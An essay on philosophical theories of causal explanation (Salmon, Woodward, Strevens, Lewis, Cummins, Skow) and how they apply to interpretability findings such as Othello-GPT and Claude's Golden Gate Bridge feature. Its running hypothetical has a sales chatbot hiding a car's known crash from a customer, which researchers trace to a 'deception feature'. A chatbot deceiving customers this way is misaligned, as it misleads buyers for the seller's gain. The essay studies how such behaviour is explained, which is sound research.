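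Salmon hoped to define explanatory relevance without a separate idea of causation. He counted a property as relevant if it changes the probability of the outcome and nothing else screens it off. This hope failed because different causal arrangements can produce the same statistics, so statistical relevance isn't always enough to identify a cause. Suppose that A causes B and B causes C. Then A and C are correlated, and B screens off one from the other. The same is true if B causes both A and C and there is no causal path between A and C. But A helps to explain C only in the first case.

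Christopher Hitchcock recounts that by 1984 Salmon himself had concluded that statistics were not enough and that explanatory relevance is irreducibly causal. Salmon's later theory traced the physical processes leading up to an event. A real causal process, such as a moving ball, can carry a mark from one place to another, but a moving shadow can't. A version of the old problem remains, because tracing a process doesn't show which of its features are relevant. For example, a chalked cue leaves a blue smudge on a billiard ball, and the ball carries the smudge to the pocket. The smudge has the right kind of causal history but doesn't help explain why the ball went in.

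### Interventions

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) starts from what an experimenter would do about the barometer, which is to move the needle and see whether a storm follows. Not every way of moving the needle is a fair test, and Woodward's definition of an intervention says which ways are. An intervention on X, used to test whether X affects Y, must meet four conditions:

1. It causes the change in X.
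2. It takes full control of X, so that X no longer responds to its usual causes.
3. It affects Y, if at all, only through X.
4. It is not correlated with anything else that affects Y by a route that avoids X.

Gripping the needle and turning it to "low" at times chosen by tossing a coin meets all four conditions. Turning it whenever the sky darkens breaks the fourth, and storms will follow for reasons unrelated to the needle. Moving the needle by lowering the pressure across the whole region breaks the third.

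In this theory, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability. Turning a barometer's needle doesn't bring on storms, so the reading isn't a cause of them. The same test separates the two arrangements that Salmon's statistics could not. Intervening on A changes C if A causes B and B causes C, but not if B causes both A and C.

Woodward takes a complicating example from Germund Hesslow. Contraceptive pills directly increase a woman's risk of thrombosis (blood clots), but they also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis. If these two effects cancelled exactly, giving women the pills would leave the overall rate of thrombosis unchanged, even though the pills cause clots. Woodward therefore also considers combinations of interventions. If an experimenter gives women the pills while holding fixed whether they are pregnant, their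 risk of thrombosis changes.

For Woodward, an explanation of Y in terms of X needs the actual value of X and a generalisation relating X to Y. The generalisation must give the right value of Y in the actual case and correctly give a different value of Y for at least one other value of X that an intervention could produce. We can then use it to answer what Woodward calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow on level ground, and cutting the pole to 6 metres would shorten the shadow to 6 metres. The shadow's length does not explain the pole's height, because someone could shorten the shadow by raising the ground where it falls, and the pole would stay the same height. No intervention on Jones's pills would make him pregnant, so the generalisation about men and pills does not explain why he isn't.

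The generalisation has to be invariant, meaning that it keeps holding under some range of interventions on the things it relates, but it doesn't have to be a law. For example, a spring pulls back with a force proportional to how far someone has stretched it. This rule holds for small stretches and fails when the spring deforms. Hempel's theory has trouble with rules like that, and with many generalisations in biology. Mendel's law of segregation, for instance, says that each of an organism's two versions of a gene has an even chance of ending up in a given egg or sperm cell, but it has known exceptions. A rule of this kind can still explain cases inside its range. The barometer rule is different because it fails whenever someone moves the needle.

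Woodward therefore counts a variable as relevant if some intervention on it would change the outcome. Critics often call this circular, since the definition of an intervention already mentions causes. Woodward agrees that he hasn't reduced causation to anything else, but argues that testing whether X causes Y requires knowledge of other causal links (what moves the needle, what else brings storms) without requiring us to know in advance whether X causes Y. This seems a fair description of how experiments work, though it won't satisfy anyone who, like Hempel, wanted an account of explanation that did not take causation for granted.

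Backup causes are also a problem. Suppose Anna's ball breaks a window, but Ben's ball would have broken it a second later if hers had missed. Preventing Anna's throw would not have saved the window. To count her throw as a cause, Woodward has to hold fixed the fact that Ben's ball did not hit the glass, and then ask what would have happened without Anna's throw.

### Stripping down a causal story

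In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens starts with a detailed, true causal story of how an outcome came about, rather than asking which single changes would alter the outcome. He then removes details to find the least detailed story that still guarantees the outcome, or at least makes it highly probable. He calls this the kairetic account, after a Greek word for a decisive point.

Strevens's account starts with a causal model, a set of true statements that causally entails the outcome. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Depth*, causal entailment means that the outcome follows from the statements by a derivation that mirrors part of the causal process that produced it.

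Take Anna's broken window, with some invented numbers, and suppose that the model contains these statements. A ball hit the pane with a momentum of 10 units. The ball was red. Mars exerted a tiny gravitational pull on the ball during its flight. The pane was made of glass that breaks whenever something hard hits it with a momentum of 3 units or more. The procedure then goes as follows:

1. Remove the statement that the ball was red. The rest still entails that the window broke, so the colour made no difference and stays out.
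2. Remove the statement about Mars. The rest still entails the breakage, so this stays out as well, even though Mars really did pull on the ball.
3. Remove the statement that a ball hit the pane. The rest no longer entails the breakage, so the statement goes back in.
4. Replace "a ball hit the pane with a momentum of 10" with the vaguer "something hard hit the pane with a momentum of 3 or more". The entailment holds, so keep the vaguer statement.
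5. Try "a momentum of 2 or more". The entailment fails, because a blow of 2.5 would have left the glass intact. Go back to 3.

The remaining factors are that something hard hit the pane with a momentum of at least 3, and that the pane was of a kind that breaks under such a blow. These are the difference-makers. If either is removed, the causal story no longer leads to the window breaking. The exact momentum affected how the window broke, perhaps even the shape of every fragment, but not whether it broke.

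A model in which Ben's ball breaks the window would have to include the false statement that his ball hit an intact pane. This procedure therefore still counts Anna's throw as a difference-maker, even though the window would have broken without it.

The contraceptive pills example shows why the entailment has to be causal. The argument is that Jones took the pills, that no man who takes them becomes pregnant, and that Jones is therefore not pregnant. If we remove the statement that he took them, the conclusion no longer follows, because the only general premise is about men who take the pills. A deletion test alone would therefore count the pills as relevant. The causal requirement excludes them because the derivation doesn't correspond to any process in Jones's body that prevents pregnancy.

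A further condition, cohesion, prevents the procedure from removing too much detail. Suppose an opera singer could also have shattered the window with a sustained note, but nobody was singing. We could then replace the statement about the blow with "either something hard hit the pane with a momentum of 3 or more, or a singer held a note at the glass's resonant frequency". This new statement is true because its first half is true. It is less specific than the statement about the blow, and together with the facts about glass it still entails the breakage. If less detail were always better, we would have to prefer the new statement.

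Strevens rules this out by requiring that the processes a model could describe form a connected family. We can reduce a blow of 10 units to 9.9, then 9.8, and so on down to 3, and every blow along the way breaks the window by the same kind of process. Any series of small changes from blows to songs, however, passes through cases in which the window survives or the statement is false. The final model is the one that does best overall on generality, cohesion and accuracy.

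For Strevens, a factor is relevant if it survives in the most abstract cohesive model that still causally entails the outcome. Cohesion is the most vulnerable part of the account. It depends on a standard for when two physical processes are similar, and a strict standard excludes explanations that seem good. For example, one can explain why a room stayed at 20 degrees by saying that it had a thermostat, without knowing whether the thermostat used a bending metal strip or a digital sensor. But those two mechanisms have little in common physically. Strevens could loosen the standard, but then it becomes harder to say why balls and singers are too different. Ned Hall's *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth*, an otherwise admiring review, criticizes both cohesion and causal entailment, and suggests a different approach to the latter.

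### Scarlet or red?

People often prefer a less detailed explanation because it filters out what is irrelevant. *Explanatory abstractions* (2016) addresses the difficulty this raises, since a more detailed explanation usually contains more information about what depends on what and so might always seem better.

Stephen Yablo's 1992 paper *Mental Causation* gives the standard example. A pigeon trained to peck only at red things sees something scarlet, which is a shade of red, and pecks. The object's being red seems to explain the peck better than its being scarlet, because the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too. Yablo's principle is that a cause should be proportional to its effect, specific enough to bring it about but no more specific.

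| Candidate cause | Does the pigeon always peck when it is present? | Does the pigeon refrain when it is absent? |
|---|---|---|
| The thing is coloured | no | yes |
| The thing is red | yes | yes |
| The thing is scarlet | yes | no |

Red is the only candidate with "yes" in both columns, because "coloured" leaves out something the pigeon needed and "scarlet" adds something it didn't need.

Under proportionality, a factor is relevant at the level of detail where it is present when the outcome occurs and absent when it doesn't. This is too strict as a condition on being a cause at all, since showing the pigeon a scarlet thing certainly made it peck. It is more plausible as a guide to which of several true causal claims explains best. Even then, critics such as Laura Franklin-Hall have pointed out that it can favour very strange causes. Suppose the pigeon also pecks whenever someone tickles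 its chin. Then "it saw something red or someone tickled it" matches the pecking better than "it saw something red", because the pigeon sometimes pecks without seeing red. The opera singer example raises the same problem, but proportionality has no equivalent of cohesion to exclude such either-or causes.

Woodward's more recent work uses a related test, conditional irrelevance. One set of variables is irrelevant to an outcome, conditional on another set, if changing the first while holding the second fixed would not change the outcome. For example, the pressure of a gas in a sealed flask depends on how its molecules move, and an experimenter could raise it by speeding them up. But once the experimenter has fixed the temperature and volume, rearranging the molecules' positions and velocities in almost any way that keeps those values makes no noticeable difference to the pressure. The molecular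 details are therefore relevant to the pressure, but irrelevant to it given the temperature and volume. Similarly, in the pigeon case, changing the shade of the thing while keeping it red does not change the pigeon's behavior.

This resembles screening off but uses interventions instead of observed frequencies. It also shows that the right level of detail depends on what is being explained. If the pigeon pecks faster at scarlet than at crimson, the shade of red is relevant to how fast it pecks but not to whether it pecks.

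Conditional irrelevance picks out the coarse variables that carry all the influence of the finer ones on the outcome. Unlike proportionality, it allows an explanation to omit the finer detail without implying that including it is a mistake. Its weak point is that it requires the finer detail to be irrelevant only in almost all cases. A few very unusual arrangements of the molecules, such as all of them rushing towards the same wall, would briefly change the pressure, so the test needs a further standard for how many such exceptions an explanation may ignore. The test also does little to determine where the coarse variables should come from. "Red or tickled" passes too, because once we know that one or the other happened, knowing which one makes no difference to the pecking.

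### Parts and wholes

In all the examples so far, the relevant factor came before the outcome and caused it. But people also explain what something does by describing its parts, and the activity of a part is not an earlier cause of the activity of the whole. When a mouse finds its way through a maze, the firing of cells in its hippocampus is part of its navigation. Carl Craver calls this relation constitutive relevance and offers a test for it in *Explaining the Brain* (2007).

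The test is called mutual manipulability. A component's activity is relevant to what the whole does if the component is part of the whole, some intervention on the component changes the whole's activity, and some intervention on the whole's activity changes the component. A researcher can damage the mouse's hippocampus and see whether navigation gets worse, or stimulate it and see whether the mouse behaves as though it were somewhere else. The researcher can also put the mouse in a maze and record whether hippocampal cells start to fire.

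Testing in both directions excludes background conditions and parts that respond to an activity without contributing to it. Stopping someone's heart prevents them from completing a list of half-written words, but working on the list has no particular effect on how the heart pumps. The heart is a background condition, and an experimenter who only removed parts would mistake it for part of the mechanism for completing words. An engine's casing warms up when the engine runs, but cooling the casing a little doesn't change how the engine turns. An experimenter who only recorded activity would mistake the casing for part of the mechanism that turns the engine.

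The main objection to Craver's test is that Woodward's interventions don't work between a whole and its parts. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued in 2016 that a whole cannot change its activity unless some of its parts change theirs. The mouse's navigating is just what its brain and body are doing, so making the mouse navigate changes those parts directly, not through the navigating. This breaks Woodward's third condition, that an intervention may affect the thing of interest only through the variable it targets. Philosophers call such an intervention "fat-handed". If every intervention on the whole is fat-handed, the half of Craver's test that requires intervening on the whole never applies.

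Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich replied in 2021 by describing the experiments differently. A researcher who puts a mouse in a maze is changing the input to the mechanism, which is what the mouse sees and smells, and not the navigating itself. The researcher then records what happens in the hippocampus. A researcher who damages the hippocampus records the output, which is the route the mouse takes. Both are ordinary causal experiments, and together they show that the hippocampus lies causally between the input and the output. On this revised view, a constitutively relevant part is one that lies between the two in this way, and mutual manipulability is evidence of constitutive relevance, not its definition.

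The reply avoids fat-handed interventions, because every step runs from an earlier event to a later one. But it also makes constitutive relevance depend on causal relevance, so the questions about detail and backups arise again within the mechanism. For example, a single molecule in a hippocampal cell may lie on the causal path from the maze to the mouse's left turn, but that alone doesn't settle whether an explanation of the turn should mention it.

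## Is a proven dependence already an explanation?

Suppose a chatbot sells used cars, and a customer asks whether one of them has ever been in an accident. The dealer's notes in the chatbot's prompt mention a crash, but the chatbot says the car has a clean history. Researchers find a direction in its activations that is usually stronger when it makes false statements than when it makes true ones. They set that direction to zero and rerun the prompt, and the chatbot mentions the crash. They check for dormant paths and for damage from the disturbance itself, and the result holds up. They name the direction the "deception feature".

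This hypothetical case shows a detected dependence about as cleanly as anyone could hope, but philosophers would still disagree about whether the researchers have explained the false answer.

### Any cause explains a little

David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation* (1986), holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. That history contains everything the event depends on, directly or through a chain of other events. Lewis's example is a car crash whose causes included an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner. Those causes had causes too, so the history also includes the driver's upbringing and the birth of his grandmother. Nobody could recite all of it, so every real explanation gives only a part, which Lewis allows to be very small. It can consist of a single cause or a description of the general kind of process at work. It can even be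 the information that a suspected cause was not part of the history, as when someone says that a CIA agent's presence at a politician's death was pure coincidence.

According to Lewis, one event depends causally on another if it would not have happened, or would have been much less probable, without the other. The researchers' ablation tested something very similar. The activity along the direction is therefore part of the causal history of the false answer, and anyone who cites it gives explanatory information, though perhaps not much. Lewis judges explanations by how much true information they contain, whether the listener already had it, and whether it covers the part of the history the listener cares about. He refuses to say how much information is enough to count as an explanation.

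Some why-questions ask why one thing happened rather than another, and only part of the causal history answers them. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. He also went because he liked places with good friends and plenty of trains, but that would equally have been a cause of a visit to Oxford, so it doesn't answer the question. Likewise, h is always 1 in the small network, so although it is a cause of the output on the input (1, 1), it can't explain why that output is 1 rather than 0, the output on (0, 1). Patching compares two inputs, so its results are better suited to such questions.

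On Woodward's theory, an explanation needs both a cause and a generalisation that can be used to answer what-if questions. In 2022, the philosopher Stefan Buijsman defended applying the theory to machine learning. Andrés Páez's *Axe the X in XAI* quotes him as saying that a counterfactual is only helpful "when it suggests a reasonable generalization".

Proving that a network depends on a feature doesn't necessarily explain its behaviour. An image classifier labelled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel, collected by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, as "banana". When the shovel was red or blue, the classifier labelled the picture correctly. So the label depended on the shovel's colour, but knowing this doesn't tell us what the classifier would do with a yellow bucket, or with a yellow shovel that filled only a corner of the frame. If we knew that it labels a picture "banana" whenever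 the picture is mostly yellow, we could predict both.

Some evidence suggests that people need rules as well as cases. Páez describes an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021) in which people saw advice from an automated system. Compared with people who saw no explanation, those who saw counterfactual cases were no better at identifying the factor behind the advice or at predicting new advice. Those who saw rules were better at identifying the factor but no better at predicting. That last result fits the theory poorly, since a generalisation should improve prediction. Van der Waa and colleagues suspected that their rules were too narrow.

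The car dealer's researchers could vary the strength of the direction and record how often the chatbot hides the crash. By Woodward's standard, the resulting generalisation would explain the false answer, even if the researchers didn't know how the later layers use the direction.

### Effects and sleeping powers

Robert Cummins, in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* (2000), would say that the same results need explaining. He notes that psychologists usually call their laws "effects". In the McGurk effect, for example, people watching a speaker tend to hear a consonant like the one the speaker's mouth appears to be making, even when the sound is different. If Maria asks why she misheard a consonant and someone tells her about the McGurk effect, she learns only that other people mishear consonants in the same way.

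Cummins thinks that statistical language hides the difference between detecting a dependence and explaining it. When psychologists say that a treatment "explains" some percentage of the variance, they mean that it made a real difference to the results, but why it did so could still be completely mysterious. A recovery score of 0.75 in a patching experiment could easily be misread in the same way, as a measure of how much the researchers have explained.

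He also argues that predicting an effect is different from explaining it. Sailors used tables to predict the tides for centuries before Newton explained them, and his explanation didn't improve the predictions. In the seventeenth century, scientists could measure how hot a nail became when someone pounded it. But the standard theory treated heat as a fluid that spreads from hotter things to cooler ones, so it couldn't explain why a cold hammer heats a nail. Understanding heat as motion explained the effect without improving their predictions. If Cummins is right, even a perfectly accurate curve relating the direction's strength to the rate of false answers would not explain the dependence.

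According to Cummins, we explain a system's abilities by analysing them into simpler abilities organised in the right way. An assembly line can build a complicated product because each worker does one simple task and the tasks follow a plan. An analysis is more interesting when the simpler abilities are much less sophisticated than the original one and different in kind, because the organisation then explains more. For the chatbot, an analysis might include a stage that retrieves the crash from the notes, another that estimates which answers lead to sales, and a third that suppresses the retrieved fact when the two conflict. None of these stages is deceptive by itself. Identifying a part whose only stated ability is "producing deception" would not explain the deception, because that is the ability that needed explaining.

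This is an old complaint. Molière mocked doctors who said that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which is just a power to put people to sleep. Cummins thinks that explaining something by placing it under a law always restates it in the same way.

Whether the complaint applies to the deception feature depends on what the name means. If "the deception feature" means "whatever it is in the chatbot that makes it deceive people", then citing it is nearly as empty as the doctors' answer. Lewis points out that even their answer isn't completely empty. He imagines that opium is inert, and that merchants who want to sell it as a sleeping drug secretly give a real one to every patient who takes it. If opium has a dormitive virtue, this story is false. In the same way, saying that something in the network made it deceive the customer rules out the possibility that a software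 filter was responsible, by deleting every mention of an accident before the customer saw it.

But the researchers did more than this. They can specify the direction as a list of numbers without mentioning deception, and they found by experiment that the false answer depended on it, when it might have made no difference. Their finding resembles Friedrich Sertürner's isolation of morphine from opium in the early nineteenth century. "Opium puts people to sleep because it contains morphine" is informative, since the active ingredient could have been something else. But pharmacologists only found the receptors that morphine binds to in the 1970s, so for well over a century doctors knew which ingredient mattered without knowing how it worked. Similarly, the researchers know that the direction matters but not how it contributes to the false answer.

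The name "deception feature" can still mislead, because the direction might track something that only accompanied the false statements, such as a salesman's manner. "The chatbot lied because its deception feature was active" would then cite a real cause but describe it wrongly. "The chatbot lied because this direction was active" would remain true, but it would sound much less like an explanation.

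Cummins's argument works well against someone who explains why a direction produces false answers by saying that it produces them, but less well against someone who cites the direction as a cause of one false answer. The McGurk effect is a pattern in what people hear, not an event inside Maria's head, whereas the activity along the direction is an event inside the network that happened before the answer.

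### Reasons, and reasons why they are reasons

So there may be two things to explain here, the false answer and its dependence on the direction. Bradford Skow's work makes this distinction precise. Suppose someone drops a rock from one metre and it lands at about 4.4 metres per second. The height is a reason why it landed at that speed. The law relating height to speed is a reason why the height is a reason for the speed. Hempel would have made the height and the law premises of a single explanation, but Skow thinks they answer different questions.

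Skow (2018), in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, distinguishes the reasons why an event occurred (first-level reasons) from the reasons why those are reasons (second-level reasons). He defends the theory that an event's first-level reasons are its causes, and argues that many supposed counterexamples confuse the two levels. His book *Reasons Why* (2016) also allows for reasons that aren't causes. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review gives the example of a room's temperature changing because its average kinetic energy changed. The change in energy was the change in temperature, described in terms of molecules, so it didn't cause the change in temperature.

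In the chatbot case, the activity along the direction is a reason the answer was false. If later layers read that activity and suppress the crash in response, that is a reason the activity led to a false answer. The ablation therefore explains something about the answer, as Lewis's view implies, but leaves the dependence unexplained, as Cummins's view implies.

Lewis's own theory leaves room for this. It covers only particular events, as he says when he discusses Walt, who is immune to smallpox because he has antibodies. The antibodies don't cause Walt's immunity, since having them is how he is immune. Lewis agrees that mentioning them explains the fact that Walt has some property or other that protects him, but that fact isn't an event, so it falls outside the theory. The fact that an answer depends on a direction isn't an event either. Lewis does extend his theory to kinds of events, by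 asking what their causal histories have in common. His example is that struck matches light because friction makes small hot spots, the heat releases oxygen from a compound in the match, and the oxygen helps the match burn. Cummins would have little reason to object to that explanation, since it describes how a match works.

Skow's two levels overlap more in a network than in the rock example. Skow claims only that *not every* reason why something is a reason for an event is itself a reason why the event happened. Some are both. In the small network y = ReLU(x₁ + h − 1), with x₁ and h both 1, setting h to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. If the −1 were −2, the output would be 0 whether h was 1 or 0, so y would no longer depend on h. The value −1 is therefore a reason why h matters. By Woodward's test it is also a cause of the output, because changing it to −2 changes the output from 1 to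 0. Similarly, every later activation that carries the direction's influence towards the chatbot's answer is a cause of that answer. A researcher who traces those activations is both listing more causes of the false answer and explaining the dependence.

Weights are a slightly different case, because they stay the same from one prompt to the next. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Skow's later book, *Causation, Explanation, and the Metaphysics of Aspect*, Skow treats a background condition as a reason why the cause causes the effect. The oxygen in a room, for instance, is a reason why striking a match caused it to light. The weights seem to be background conditions in this sense. Even if oxygen and weights are causes too, a researcher who knows that the direction matters still has to find out which weights make it matter.

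### More what-if questions

Christopher Hitchcock and Woodward proposed in 2003 that one explanation is deeper than another if we can use its generalisation to correctly answer a wider range of what-if questions. For example, we can use Galileo's rule that falling objects gain speed at a constant rate to work out how fast a stone would land if dropped from higher up. With Newton's theory, we can also work out how the stone would fall if the Earth were twice as massive.

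The same small network shows how an explanation can start with a single ablation and become deeper. Suppose h copies the second input, x₂, and the actual input is (1, 1).

| What the researcher knows | What if h were 0.5? | What if x₁ were 0 and h stayed at 1? | What if x₂ were 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting h to 0 changes y from 1 to 0 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| On this input, y equals h for any h from 0 upwards | y = 0.5 | unknown | unknown |
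| y = ReLU(x₁ + h − 1) | y = 0.5 | y = 0 | unknown |
| The formula, and that h copies x₂ | y = 0.5 | y = 0 | y = 0 |

Each row lets us answer more questions than the one above, and there is no obvious row at which explanation begins. On a generous reading, even the top row meets Woodward's minimum, because the normal and ablated runs together make a rule with two entries. So if depth is the only measure, any line between detecting a dependence and explaining it would be arbitrary.

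Another distinction remains, because the questions are about different things. The top two rows cover only changes to h, so they don't show when y would stop depending on h. That requires knowing how h combines with everything else. In the chatbot case, a researcher might test the direction at a hundred strengths and still not know whether it would affect the reply if the customer wrote in French or the developers retrained the final layers. Knowing how the later layers use the direction would help with both. This knowledge also comes in degrees, since the researcher may understand only part of that computation, but measuring at more strengths won't provide it.

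The number of what-if questions an account answers also can't be the only measure of how well it explains. A table listing every possible input to a network with its output would answer every what-if question about inputs but explain very little. Cummins makes a related point about theories in general, that if any theory can fit the data, then so can one that doesn't describe the underlying mechanism. Hitchcock and Woodward's idea works better with an added requirement that an explanation leave out detail that makes no difference, like the requirements used to choose between "red" and "scarlet" in the pigeon example.

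### Causal chains without gaps

Some researchers still want to require that an explanation describe a mechanism. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field by the kind of explanation it produces, which must meet four conditions. The explanation must be about the network itself rather than the larger software system around it (model-level). It must refer to things that really exist inside the network (ontic). It must trace a causal chain from cause to effect with no unexplained gaps (causal-mechanistic). And it must make predictions that could prove wrong (falsifiable).

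The deception feature fails the causal-mechanistic condition because the researchers know only the two ends of the causal chain, not the steps between them. Inventing those steps would not help. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires its intermediate steps to match the network's activations layer by layer. An account in which the chatbot retrieves the crash and then suppresses it might predict every answer correctly and still be wrong, if the activations show that the chatbot never retrieved the crash.

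Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite both Lewis and Woodward when they introduce causal-mechanistic explanation, but neither philosopher requires an explanation to give a causal chain without gaps. Lewis thought that an ordinary causal process is continuous, so any list of its stages leaves some out. A run of a neural network, by contrast, consists of a finite number of arithmetic steps, and anyone who has the weights can calculate each one exactly. The complete chain is therefore available from the start, but it consists of billions of multiplications and nobody can follow it.

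For this reason Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to compress what they describe, by exploiting its regularities in a way that people can understand. But a compressed account leaves things out, and they accept that how much it should leave out depends on its purpose. Guaranteeing that a safety-critical system behaves well requires more precision than steering a chatbot roughly in the right direction. "No gaps" must then mean no gaps at some chosen level of detail. This requirement still excludes a bare ablation result, which doesn't describe the middle of the chain at any level, but it doesn't identify a single point at which an account becomes complete.

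### Understanding instead

Páez would rather give up the word "explanation" in this area. He argues that the standard theories of explanation don't fit neural networks. A list of weights isn't a law of nature. The numbers that pass between layers aren't physical processes of the kind Salmon had in mind, so talk of mechanisms is only an analogy. An explanation also has to be true, but Páez says nobody can verify which weights a deep network uses.

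The argument about weights fails for anyone who has the network's files. Páez relies on the fact that many different settings of the weights would fit the training data about equally well. We therefore can't work out the weights from the data, but a developer can read them directly. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi emphasise, researchers know a network's weights exactly and can change any activation as precisely as they like. Páez's point has more force for outsiders who can only send prompts to a company's chatbot. His argument about mechanisms depends on a physical theory of causation. He accepts that a counterfactual theory such as Woodward's avoids the problem he raises, though he thinks it has others.

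Independently of these arguments, Páez proposes that researchers aim for understanding, which he describes as an ability to use what one knows. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Henk de Regt, a student can correctly say that global warming happens because carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is increasing, and still not understand why it happens. To understand, the student also has to grasp how the increase leads to warming, through something like a model of the greenhouse effect. Someone who understands a system can work out what would happen if parts of it were different, and can often repair it or exploit its weaknesses. Others can test these abilities directly. Páez adds that a simplified model, such as a short decision tree that roughly imitates a network, can provide understanding even though it is strictly false.

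Like the student, the car dealer's researchers could show that they understand the dependence by predicting, before running anything, which customers the chatbot will mislead and which changes to the network will stop it from misleading them.

Practical success can be too easy a test, though. A sailor with a good tide table can plan a year of voyages without knowing anything about the moon. Páez could reply that the sailor can't say how the tides would change if the moon were closer. But then the sailor differs from someone who understands the tides in the range of what-if questions each can answer. This brings back Hitchcock and Woodward's measure of depth, and with it the need to say which questions count.

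### Which disagreements are about words

Several of these disputes would disappear if people stopped using the disputed word. De Regt denies that the student understands why the planet is warming. Lewis suggests that understanding why an event happened may just mean having explanatory information about it, in which case the student understands a little. Yet they could agree about everything the student knows and can do. Whether to call a single ablation an explanation is the same kind of question, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition is partly a decision about what one field should count as its results.

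The label may affect what researchers test, even though Páez's preference for "understanding" also looks like a matter of wording. He cites a survey by Keane and colleagues (2021) of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations of AI systems. Only 36 of them included a user study, so most included no test of whether their explanations helped anyone.

Other disagreements would remain whatever words people used. A researcher who claims to have explained the chatbot's deception may mean only that this answer was false because a certain direction was active, which the ablation supports. If the researcher also claims to know why activity along that direction produces false answers, the ablation isn't enough evidence.

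People also disagree about which mechanism a particular network has. *Evaluating Explanations*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, describes a case in which two groups of researchers gave apparently valid explanations of the same model. The mechanisms they proposed were inconsistent with each other, so both groups can't be right, however "explanation" is defined.

The largest factual disagreement may be about whether most networks contain mechanisms that people can follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hope that they do the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and present it as a conjecture that the field needs to succeed. If it is false for some behaviour, researchers might find every feature the behaviour depends on but never be able to explain why it depends on them in terms a person could follow.

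## How do these theories sort interpretability findings?

The used-car chatbot was invented, so its deception feature could behave as neatly as the argument required, but published findings are messier. Three well-known ones are a board that a network tracks while predicting moves in a game, a feature that made a chatbot talk about a bridge, and unspoken words that affect a model's answers. A useful fourth case is h, the component that is always 1 in the small network y = ReLU(x₁ + h − 1), because the theories differ most on it.

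### A board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs against another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game as a list of squares, without a board or any rules, and learned to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy.

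Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Small neural networks used as probes were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on the activations of an untrained network.

Even a probe this accurate doesn't show whether the network uses the board. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that the activations might record only the moves, and the probe might have learned enough about Othello to work out the board from them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes someone who hears calls that nearly always name legal moves in an ongoing game, and then finds seeds laid out in a grid that matches the board. To test whether the caller consults the seeds, as the match suggests,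 the listener would have to move a seed and see whether the calls change.

Li and colleagues did the equivalent by choosing a square, adjusting the activations until the probe's output for that square changed, and comparing the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the edit reduced the average number of wrong or missing moves from 2.68 to 0.12. Over a further 1,000 positions, which no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised the legal moves for unreachable positions, so it probably has some general way of computing legal moves from a board.

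Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. A direction that corresponds to black discs on one turn corresponds to white discs on the next, so a linear probe for colour can't use it. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right up to 99.6% of the time. Adding one of these directions to the activations worked about as well as the earlier, more complicated edits, with an average of 0.10 errors compared with 2.72 when no edit was made.

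*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked the probes against a stricter baseline, the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. The linear probe scored 0.99 and closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. A linear probe is too simple to work out the results of the flips from a list of moves, so the activations contain those results. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven other language models trained on Othello also learned the layout of the board, and in similar ways.

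*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the usual account, in which the network updates its record of the board and then uses that record to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues explained part of the updating. A square stops being empty as soon as someone plays there, and attention heads in the first layer pass on which squares players have used. Their output is nearly opposite to the "empty" direction, with an average cosine similarity of −0.862 (−1 would be exactly opposite).

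The usual account doesn't explain why, in the second half of a game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does. Yet editing the board still reduces the errors there, from 1.988 to 0.112. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may have more than one way of finding legal moves, or that it may make a rough prediction early and use the board to refine it.

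### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In May 2024, researchers at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to look for features in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge and on pictures of it. When the researchers fixed this feature's activation at ten times its usual maximum, the model mentioned the bridge where it was not relevant, and described itself as the bridge when asked about its physical form.

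The amplified feature clearly caused these answers, but this may not explain the model's ordinary references to the bridge, because the feature is never that strong in normal use. If a patient falls asleep after taking ten times the usual dose of a drug, we learn that the drug can cause sleep, but not whether the usual dose does. To explain an ordinary reference, researchers would have to change the feature within its normal range, for instance by removing it while the model was discussing San Francisco.

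### Words the model doesn't output

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied later Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They calculated a direction in the activations for each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. They estimated how small changes in the activations affect the model's output, immediately or later in the text, and averaged the effects over a thousand prompts. If the "spider" direction is active, the model is in a position to output "spider" at some point, even if it never does. They argue that these directions act as a workspace, a shared format that many parts of the network can read.

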